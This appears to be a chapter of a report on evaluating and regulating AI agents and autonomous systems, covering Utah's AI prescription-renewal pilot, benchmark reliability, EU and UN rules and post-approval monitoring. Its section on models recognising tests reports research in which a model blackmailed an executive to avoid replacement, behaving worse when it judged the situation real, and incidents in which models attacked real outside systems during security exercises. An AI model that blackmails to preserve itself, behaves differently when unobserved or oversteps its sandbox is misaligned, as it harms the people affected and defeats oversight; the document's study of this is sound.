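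For phase one, the agreement requires Doctronic to measure how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. The office says that lighter review usually requires a specific rate of agreement between doctors and the AI, and that a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. Outsiders would need to know the required rate to check such a decision.

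### What the doctors' agreement shows

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the reviewer wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

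About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office concluded that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

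These results are encouraging evidence about a doctor and an AI working together, but weaker evidence about the AI alone, because a doctor had to authorise every prescription. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

A second doctor reviewed cases where the first had doubts, but Fierce Healthcare describes no second review of cases where the first doctor and the AI agreed. Errors they shared would therefore have gone unnoticed, as in the early study of Google's eye software. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If it never asked about a new medicine, the file might still look complete and reassuring to the reviewer. This is a realistic worry because the Oxford-led experiment with chatbots found that people often left out important symptoms.

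The American College of Physicians (2026) told Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wants independent studies that also count the significant problems the AI misses, and it warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Reviewers could reduce that bias by recording their own decision before they see the AI's.

Tests need to count missed problems separately from the overall agreement rate. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe to renew. A program that approved everything would agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time and catch none of the 20. Doctronic's AI doesn't approve everything, since it refers more than a quarter of its cases, but its agreement rate doesn't measure what share of the unsafe requests it catches.

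To show with 95% confidence that an agent catches at least 95% of unsafe requests, testers would need to see it catch 59 in a row. If 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, that would take about 2,950 requests, and 250 requests would include only about five unsafe ones. Testers could reach 59 sooner by having actors present known problems, such as a patient on the blood thinner apixaban who mentions black stools, a possible sign of bleeding. Testers of driverless cars similarly use simulators to present rare hazards more often.

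The sampling in phase three would also miss rare errors. If the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000, it makes about ten such mistakes a month. A random 5% sample has only a 40% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Even if the sample includes a mistake, the patient may already have taken the drug.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where it was too cautious. That would save doctors' time, but it could also let through some requests that the extra caution now stops. Doctronic would need to measure missed problems before and after the change to see whether they had increased.

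### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in May.

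The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It added that the AI must carry out a full assessment and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. The reply is a sound defence of phase one, but it does not show that the later phases will be safe, which was the board's larger concern.

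The dispute stems from a disagreement about what the AI should be compared with. The board describes what a careful doctor does with a refill request. Doctronic's proposal describes clinicians who often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, in a state where all but five counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of their area. If the alternative is a hurried renewal, or no medicine because the patient can't get an appointment, an AI that asks eight sets of questions may be an improvement. The published agreement rates can't settle the question because they compare the AI with doctors reviewing its work, not with ordinary practice.

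The same comparison matters for medical records. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to a patient's health record, and weighed the advantages against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, lists improved requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

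The board and the office now have a joint working group, and the slides include a request for help with about 40 new proposals. They also describe a possible longer-term model that resembles a doctor's training. The federal regulator would evaluate the AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing division would keep enforcing standards afterwards. Another option is a framework modelled on clinical trials.

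Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device that needs federal review. Utah can't settle that question by itself, but it has continued to expand its pilots. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review.

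### What agent benchmarks measure

Utah is monitoring one agent as it does one job with real patients, but most evidence about agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored automatically or by experts. Like other controlled tests, benchmarks are useful for comparing systems and rejecting bad ones.

Medical benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well an agent will do the job. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, finds that most studies of medical agents rely on public datasets, old records, simulated clinics or limited expert judgement. Test questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, and some benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish between good systems. A model that does well on a static test may still fail when it has to use tools, keep long records and complete a consultation, so *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026)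 recommends judging readiness separately at each level of autonomy.

*Doctorina MedBench* (2026) tests whether an AI can question a simulated patient, reach a diagnosis and recommend what to do next. This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, but its designers warn that the benchmark does not support claims that an AI is fit for autonomous use.

A score can also leave out things that matter. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examined four agents that build medical prediction models by themselves. Developers usually direct such agents to maximise only how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A clinic also needs accurate risk estimates and a model that works for different groups of patients. A model that gives two patients risks of 40% and 20% may rank them correctly even though their true risks are 4% and 2%. Zhou and colleagues conclude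 that performance on the main task alone is not enough to assess these agents.

Scoring errors can also make test results misleading. In 2025, Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%. Some customers asked for changes that the airline's policy forbids, so the correct outcome was an unchanged database, and the scoring program did not distinguish a polite refusal from silence.

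Tests based on paid work avoid some of these problems. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is of little use for judging today's products. The method is still valuable because it tests whether a client could use the work, and a client won't pay for a floor plan that is only 80% correct.

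### Averages and errors that nobody can undo

Suppose two agents manage a company's customer records. One completes 98% of its tasks and asks a person about the rest. The other completes 99.5%, but in one task out of every 1,000 it permanently deletes a record. At 200 tasks a day, the second agent destroys a record about every five days, despite its higher completion rate.

An approver should therefore sort failures by their consequences and set a separate limit for irreversible ones. Utah's office follows a version of this rule, requiring more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. A company can also make mistakes reversible by holding deleted records for 30 days or delaying large payments until a person has checked them. These measures may reduce the risk more cheaply than another year of testing.

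Averages also hide inconsistency. Errors add up over a run of tasks, as they did for the robot on its 200-step shift. If its errors are independent, an agent that gets each task right 90% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten in a row. It would need to get each one right about 99.5% of the time to have a 95% chance.

Real errors are seldom independent. Two agents might both average 90% across ten kinds of task, one because it fails at random on any of them and the other because it always fails at one kind and always succeeds at the rest. A company can use the second agent for the nine kinds it handles reliably. A benchmark that tries each task once may give both agents the same score. To tell them apart, testers have to repeat each task and record the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds every time.

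*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests software agents with simulated customers who contact a shop or an airline. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the model was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

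Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. That suits an agent that drafts code, because a programmer can run each draft and keep one that works. It is the wrong measure for an agent that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy, because the patient gets whatever the first attempt prescribes.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They checked whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes, can predict its own failures and avoids severe ones. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

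### Models that recognise a test

Relying on repeated trials means assuming that the agent will behave at work as it does in the test. That assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars because engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. Language models can learn from training to tell tests from real use, because test scenarios tend to be tidier than real life and often contain a contrived opportunity to misbehave.

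In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to tell which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. The models did better when the transcripts showed an agent using tools than when they showed ordinary conversation.

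Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic placed models in a fictional firm, where they could read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

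In that comparison, the model sorted the runs itself, so some other difference between them may have affected both its conclusion and its conduct. Anthropic later suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and some of these interventions made harmful behaviour more common. Together, the results give an approver good reason to suspect that a clean test record overstates how well a model will behave.

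Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. They can also wait until the agent has made its decisions before choosing which ones to review, so that nothing in the task reveals whether anyone will check. The random sampling in Utah's third phase has this advantage over the first phase, in which a doctor checks everything.

### When the simulation was real

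In 2026, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models access to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

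In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour to be misaligned, despite the testers' error. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which do not include a separate one that British government testers reported. The company was judging its own products, although its judgement was unflattering.

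The instruction made the exercises a poor guide to how agents ordinarily behave, because an action that is harmless in a simulation can be a crime outside it. But an agent at work can also be wrong about whether its actions have real effects. For example, an employee may tell it that a database is a copy when it is the original. A good test would therefore include evidence that contradicts the instructions and check whether the agent stops to ask.

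Testers should also never rely on the model's beliefs to contain it. They need barriers that work whatever the model believes, monitoring that can halt the run, and someone to confirm before each exercise that the barriers are in place, even if the model has been told that the test environment is closed off.

### The compliance route

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is closer to Europe's rules for machinery. It lists high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a product that needs outside assessment under certain other EU safety laws, or if it protects people from such a product.

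The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and design the system to record events automatically. It must tell users about the system's limits and enable people to oversee the system effectively, which includes helping them stay aware of automation bias. The system must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The Act requires testing against measures and thresholds the provider has set beforehand, but it sets no general pass mark.

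Before sale, the system goes through a conformity assessment, a check that it and its documentation meet these requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider can do the assessment itself. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which Google's eye-screening system also carried.

These duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the supporting standards were late. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

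This system is hard to apply to general-purpose agents because most of its duties depend on an intended purpose. A developer may sell an agent for office work and say in the instructions that it is not for hiring. If a customer then uses it to rank job applicants, the customer can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The company that chose the use is then responsible, but it may know little about how the model was trained or how it fails.

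Standards for agents are at an early stage. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, asked for information on securing agents. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, shared protocols and security research. NIST has also been consulting on how an agent should prove its identity and receive permission to act. Such standards would help a company keep its purchasing agent out of the payroll system, but not determine whether the agent buys the right things.

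A European-style compliance file would probably have improved Utah's pilot before it began. An assessor comparing the evidence with the intended purpose would have seen that a study of urgent care provides little evidence about renewals. The requirement to set thresholds would have revealed that pass marks were missing. A pharmacist could also have questioned the list of medicines without running any software. Utah later removed two of them, including flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. The file could not have shown how often the AI fails to ask a patient the question that matters, because measuring that requires testing the AI with patients.

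The most valuable document for the cybersecurity exercises would have been a short checklist with a line requiring a named person to confirm that the models could not reach the internet. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not necessarily have required it, since cybersecurity exercises are not on the list of high-risk uses. This check would have kept the models away from real systems, but it would not have revealed that they would carry on when the evidence suggested their targets were real.

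## What keeps an approval valid after the system changes?

An approval covers one version of a system in one setting, and either can change the next day. Once Doctronic tunes its AI to approve more prescription renewals, for example, the agreement rates from the pilot's first months will have been measured on a version that patients no longer use.

A system's surroundings can change without any decision by its developer. A city may allow hire scooters on a shuttle's route, or a hospital may move its main entrance. Knowledge of hazards can change too. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it, every other robotaxi company had a new hazard to consider, even though its own software had not changed.

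### How a fix can make a system worse

Suppose the hospital shuttles keep braking for steam from a laundry vent. The software scores each object from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a person, and brakes if the score is above 0.3. Engineers raise this threshold to 0.5.

| | Brake above 0.3 | Brake above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops per week | 300 | 60 |
| People missed per 100,000 encounters | 10 | 40 |

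A test at the laundry would show a large improvement. Engineers would normally also do regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that nothing has got worse. But if they rerun 500 random encounters with people, there is only about an 18% chance that the new version misses anyone.

Engineers can learn more by running both versions on the same 100,000 recordings and studying the cases where they disagree. In this example, the new version misses 30 people whom the old one detects, few enough to examine one by one. If most of them are in wheelchairs, the engineers have found a serious fault that doesn't show up in the average. Recordings are less useful for judging what happens next, because the people in them can't react to a shuttle that behaves differently.

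Changing one part of a system can also disrupt an unchanged part, as when Waymo's new predictions led its cars to drive past school buses.

### Re-approving significant changes

UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, covers vehicles that allow software updates. According to the text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, changing configuration parameters is an update, so raising the braking threshold would count as one.

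The maker must first have a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the VCA, describes its assessment as an audit that includes interviews. The Dutch authority, RDW, issues a certificate for up to three years and can withdraw it early, according to its *Software updates*.

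Before each update, the maker must work out which systems it could affect, including those that depend on the one being changed. It must consider whether the update adds or alters functions and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. It must record its answers, the purpose of the update, confirmation that the update passed its tests, and whether it asked for an approval. ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), which explains India's equivalent standard, asks whether an update affects compliance "directly or indirectly". Indirect effects matter for the shuttles because a change meant to make the ride smoother also affects pedestrian safety.

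If a change affects an approval, the maker goes back to the authority. Under the usual UN procedure, the authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or require a further test report. Vehicles can carry an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. The number changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval, and an inspector can read it through the vehicle's diagnostic port.

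This arrangement spares authorities from examining every update to the radio, but it lets the maker decide which updates need outside review. If the shuttle company classifies its new threshold as a passenger comfort change, the authority may never learn that the shuttle misses pedestrians. Boeing's rating of the MCAS hazard as "major" had a similar effect, because every later check relied on it. An authority could guard against this by re-examining a random sample of the updates that makers judged insignificant.

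The regulation also requires that a vehicle can return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if a wireless update fails or stops partway. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly, so the maker needs its own plan for reversing such an update.

Review delays updates that fix dangerous faults. If a fault injures one person every two weeks, about three people will be injured during a six-week review. The operator can protect people without skipping the review by suspending the affected route or lowering speeds while the authority examines the repair, provided the restriction doesn't create a hazard of its own.

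Officials are still working out how to treat cars already on the road. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2026 proposal that would let makers seek separate approvals for the software in new and registered vehicles, and extend an approval for an update after production has ended. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the update system and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. It proposed that one authority do both. Britain warned in its comments of huge consequences for makers that use several authorities.

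### Approving changes in advance

US medical regulators let a maker get permission for future changes when it first applies to sell a device. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a maker with a "predetermined change control plan" doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

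A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. It describes the intended modifications, sets out how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. A plan for an eye-screening program might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain the program to read images from a new camera |
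| Method | Test it on 1,000 patients from clinics that supplied no training images, and release it only if sensitivity is at least 85% and specificity at least 82.5% on both the old and new cameras |
| Impact | More clinics can use the program, but it may become less accurate on the old camera |

If the retrained program fails, the maker keeps the old version in use. The maker can't lower the pass mark after seeing the results, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission. The program's intended use must also stay the same, so a maker can't use a plan to turn a test for diabetic retinopathy into a test for glaucoma.

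The method needs careful drafting. If it let each version be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, a program that started at 87.2% sensitivity could fall to 77.2% after ten updates, each of which complied with the plan. Setting a fixed minimum prevents this, as does comparing every new version with the one the regulator originally approved.

The plan should also require testing on new patients. Poschkamp and colleagues tested RetCAD on the same patients they had used to tune it. A maker that did this with every update could report steady progress even if its program got no better at reading new images.

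It is unclear how many devices have such plans. It would be more informative to know how many updates makers have released under these plans and how many they have had to withdraw.

Such plans suit changes whose effects a maker can predict and measure. The shuttle company could get advance permission to set its threshold anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, as long as the shuttle misses no more people than before. But a plan would have prevented Waymo's school-bus fault only if someone had thought to include a stopped school bus in the tests.

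### Permission that widens and narrows

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a regulator certify a system for specific uses in specific contexts, then revise the list of approved combinations as evidence accumulates. A drone might be allowed to deliver parcels in a suburb but not in a city centre. David Danks, a co-author, proposed staged approval for driverless cars with Alex John London in 2018.

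The process begins with a model that describes the system's components, the contexts where the system should work, what counts as success in each, and how much variation the system must handle. Developers test the model and components in the laboratory, then try the system in real settings under close control, looking for conditions that make it fail. Finally, they monitor it in ordinary use, where they also look for cases in which it does what its designers intended but not what its users wanted. After a bad result at any stage, developers may return to an earlier one.

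In one example of the model, a drone crosses a grid of road junctions while a delivery robot moves around below. The drone loses its connection with probability p₁ and must then land where it is and stay there until it reconnects, with probability p₂. Landing on the robot's square counts as an incident. A computer finds the flight policy most likely to deliver the parcel without an incident, and calculates the chance of success for different values of p₁ and p₂.

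The designers might at first assume that the two probabilities are equal. Under that assumption, the drone succeeds at least 93% of the time. If tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers repeat the calculation with separate values. They might then allow flights only where p₁ is no more than 0.15.

Suppose the drone loses its connection in 30 of 300 trials in a suburb. The 95% confidence interval for p₁ runs from about 7% to 14%, so the suburb qualifies. A year later, after a tower block has gone up, the drone loses its connection in 50 of 300 trials, or about 17%. The operator must stop flying there until it fits a better radio or adds a signal mast. A rule that applies only to software updates would not have covered this change, because the drone's software is the same.

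In a city, flat roofs could give the drone safe places to land. With these roofs in the model, there is a policy that avoids the robot whatever the connection quality, but the drone may wait on a roof for a very long time. The designers would have to add the drone's battery to the model.

The 93% figure comes from a grid model that leaves out the wind and overhead wires real drones meet. Bakirtzis and colleagues reason that a system that is unsafe in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in the real one. A system that is safe in the model may still be unsafe in the real world, so they combine the model with physical tests. They also accept that any guarantee can fail, because its assumptions may be wrong.

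London and Danks take drug regulation as proof that permission can be expanded in stages, though they say its procedures can't simply be copied. Unlike people in a drug trial, for example, a pedestrian hasn't agreed to help test a car. They accept this objection but reply that some learning has to happen on real roads, and that it is better to have a regulator with the power to stop the experiment. They also expect political resistance, because the costs would fall on a few companies while the benefits would be spread across the public.

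A permission is likely to be harder to narrow than to widen. By the time the tower block goes up, the drone company has hired staff and residents expect their parcels. A limit on p₁ is much easier to enforce if the company accepted it before the first flight.

The three approaches would treat the hospital shuttles differently.

| Approach | Before the new braking threshold goes into use | If the hospital moves its entrance |
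|---|---|---|
| Regulation 156 | The maker assesses it and returns to the authority if it affects an approval | No reassessment unless the software changes too |
| Plan approved in advance | The maker runs tests that the authority has already accepted | The plan helps only if it covers the new conditions |
| Dynamic certification | The maker and regulator review where the new version may run | The regulator can restrict the service until there is new evidence |

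A regulator could combine them, for example by accepting a plan for routine updates within a permission that it can still narrow.

### Warnings before anyone is hurt

A regulator needs early warning signs to narrow a permission before people are hurt. Safety specialists call signs such as near misses and hard braking "leading indicators", and call crashes and injuries "lagging indicators". TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, a British report, recommends using both. Leading indicators supply far more data, but their link to crash risk is not yet well established.

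In the European Commission's test of such indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs, where random guessing would score 0.5. These scores summarise performance across all alarm thresholds, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. One can estimate that rate roughly by assuming that the measurements follow bell curves of equal width in crashes and in normal driving.

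| Crashes that set off the alarm | Normal driving that sets it off, using distance | Normal driving that sets it off, using time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% | 30% |
| 90% | 34% | 47% |

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 short stretches of driving ends in a crash. A million stretches would then include ten crashes, and the distance alarm set to catch 80% of them would catch eight. It would also go off in about 200,000 stretches without a crash. That is about 25,000 false alarms for each crash it catches, too many for any regulator to investigate.

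The same indicator can still be useful for comparing a fleet before and after an update. If the alarm normally goes off in 5% of stretches, or about 5,000 out of 100,000, and goes off in 5,500 out of 100,000 after the update, the difference is about five times what chance would typically produce, so something has probably changed.

It is harder to tell whether the change is dangerous. A machine that reacts faster than the human drivers in the Commission's data may follow more closely without extra risk. Distance is also always short just before a rear-end crash, so an indicator can score well without giving much warning. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compared safety measures on ordinary motorway driving and on crashes and near misses, and found no dominant agreement among them.

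*From Lagging to Leading* (2026) studies hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on particular stretches of road. A fleet that expands onto riskier roads may therefore brake hard more often even if its software is as good as before.

Some of the most useful signals test a specific claim in the safety case. Suppose the safety case relies on the shuttle detecting people at least 30 metres away, with about two exceptions a week. Engineers can check this in the shuttle's logs by starting from the point where it clearly detected someone at close range and working back to when it should first have detected them. They can also compare the rates of remote help requests, sensor faults and traffic violations with the rates they expected.

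Even a good limit will cause false alarms if officials check it often enough. At an average of two late detections a week, the chance of seven or more in any one week is about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year of weekly checks is about 21%. A sensible first response would be to slow the shuttles and examine the cases, and to suspend service only if the problem is real. UN Regulation 185 will require makers to report significant occurrences after approval, but an operator that monitors its own signals can act before one happens.

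### When one company's failure becomes everyone's test

An accident in one fleet can also lead to safety changes in others. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice affected its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots held the aircraft in a stall. Bauranov reports that airline pilots around the world then had to train for high-altitude stalls. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330s and A340s, and other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions.

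The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall of vehicles that share a defective design, but it can't make one company test for a mistake found in another company's vehicles. Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue directives to every operator of autonomous vehicles on public roads. A directive would describe the unsafe behaviour and set a deadline for testing and correcting it, but each company would choose its own repair.

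He also proposes that NHTSA define common incident categories and collect reports of emergency braking, sensor failures and remote takeovers as well as crashes. Companies could report near misses confidentially, as American pilots have been able to since 1976 through a system run by NASA. Independent investigators would publish their findings on the most serious incidents.

The wording of a directive would matter a great deal. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hooked a metal barrier and kept moving. A directive about cars moving off after any contact might have exposed that fault, while one about people trapped under cars might not have. But a rule that a car must never move after contact would be dangerous on a level crossing.

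The most serious objection to issuing a directive for every make of driverless car is that their designs differ. The comparison with aviation is weaker here than Bauranov suggests, because the FAA's airworthiness directives normally apply only to products of the same type design. A fault in one company's software may be impossible in another's, and a lorry that carries no passengers doesn't have the risk of a passenger opening a door into traffic. Regulators could deal with this by letting a company show that the hazard can't arise in its vehicles, but they would need to check such claims because a company may be wrong about its own design.

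Bauranov answers the objection about cost by arguing that the industry has only a handful of operators, whose vehicles record detailed evidence, so investigators can find causes faster than in aviation. But designing and validating a new test may cost a company with ten cars nearly as much as one with thousands, which would favour a large operator like Waymo. NHTSA would need experts to write the directives and judge the results, and it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. It would have to limit directives to failures that could seriously hurt someone and plausibly occur in other designs.

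Confidentiality is easier to manage, because a rival needs to know what the car did and in what conditions, not how its software works. London and Danks would let the regulator demand all the data, protect trade secrets, and pass on lessons that competitors would not share directly. But too much secrecy would keep others from learning those lessons. Tesla's incident summaries in the federal database are already redacted, so outsiders can learn little from them. NHTSA could publish the scenario and each company's result while keeping the raw logs private.

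Passing the test once would protect the public only until the next update. Each company would have to add the scenario to its regression tests and run it on every later version.
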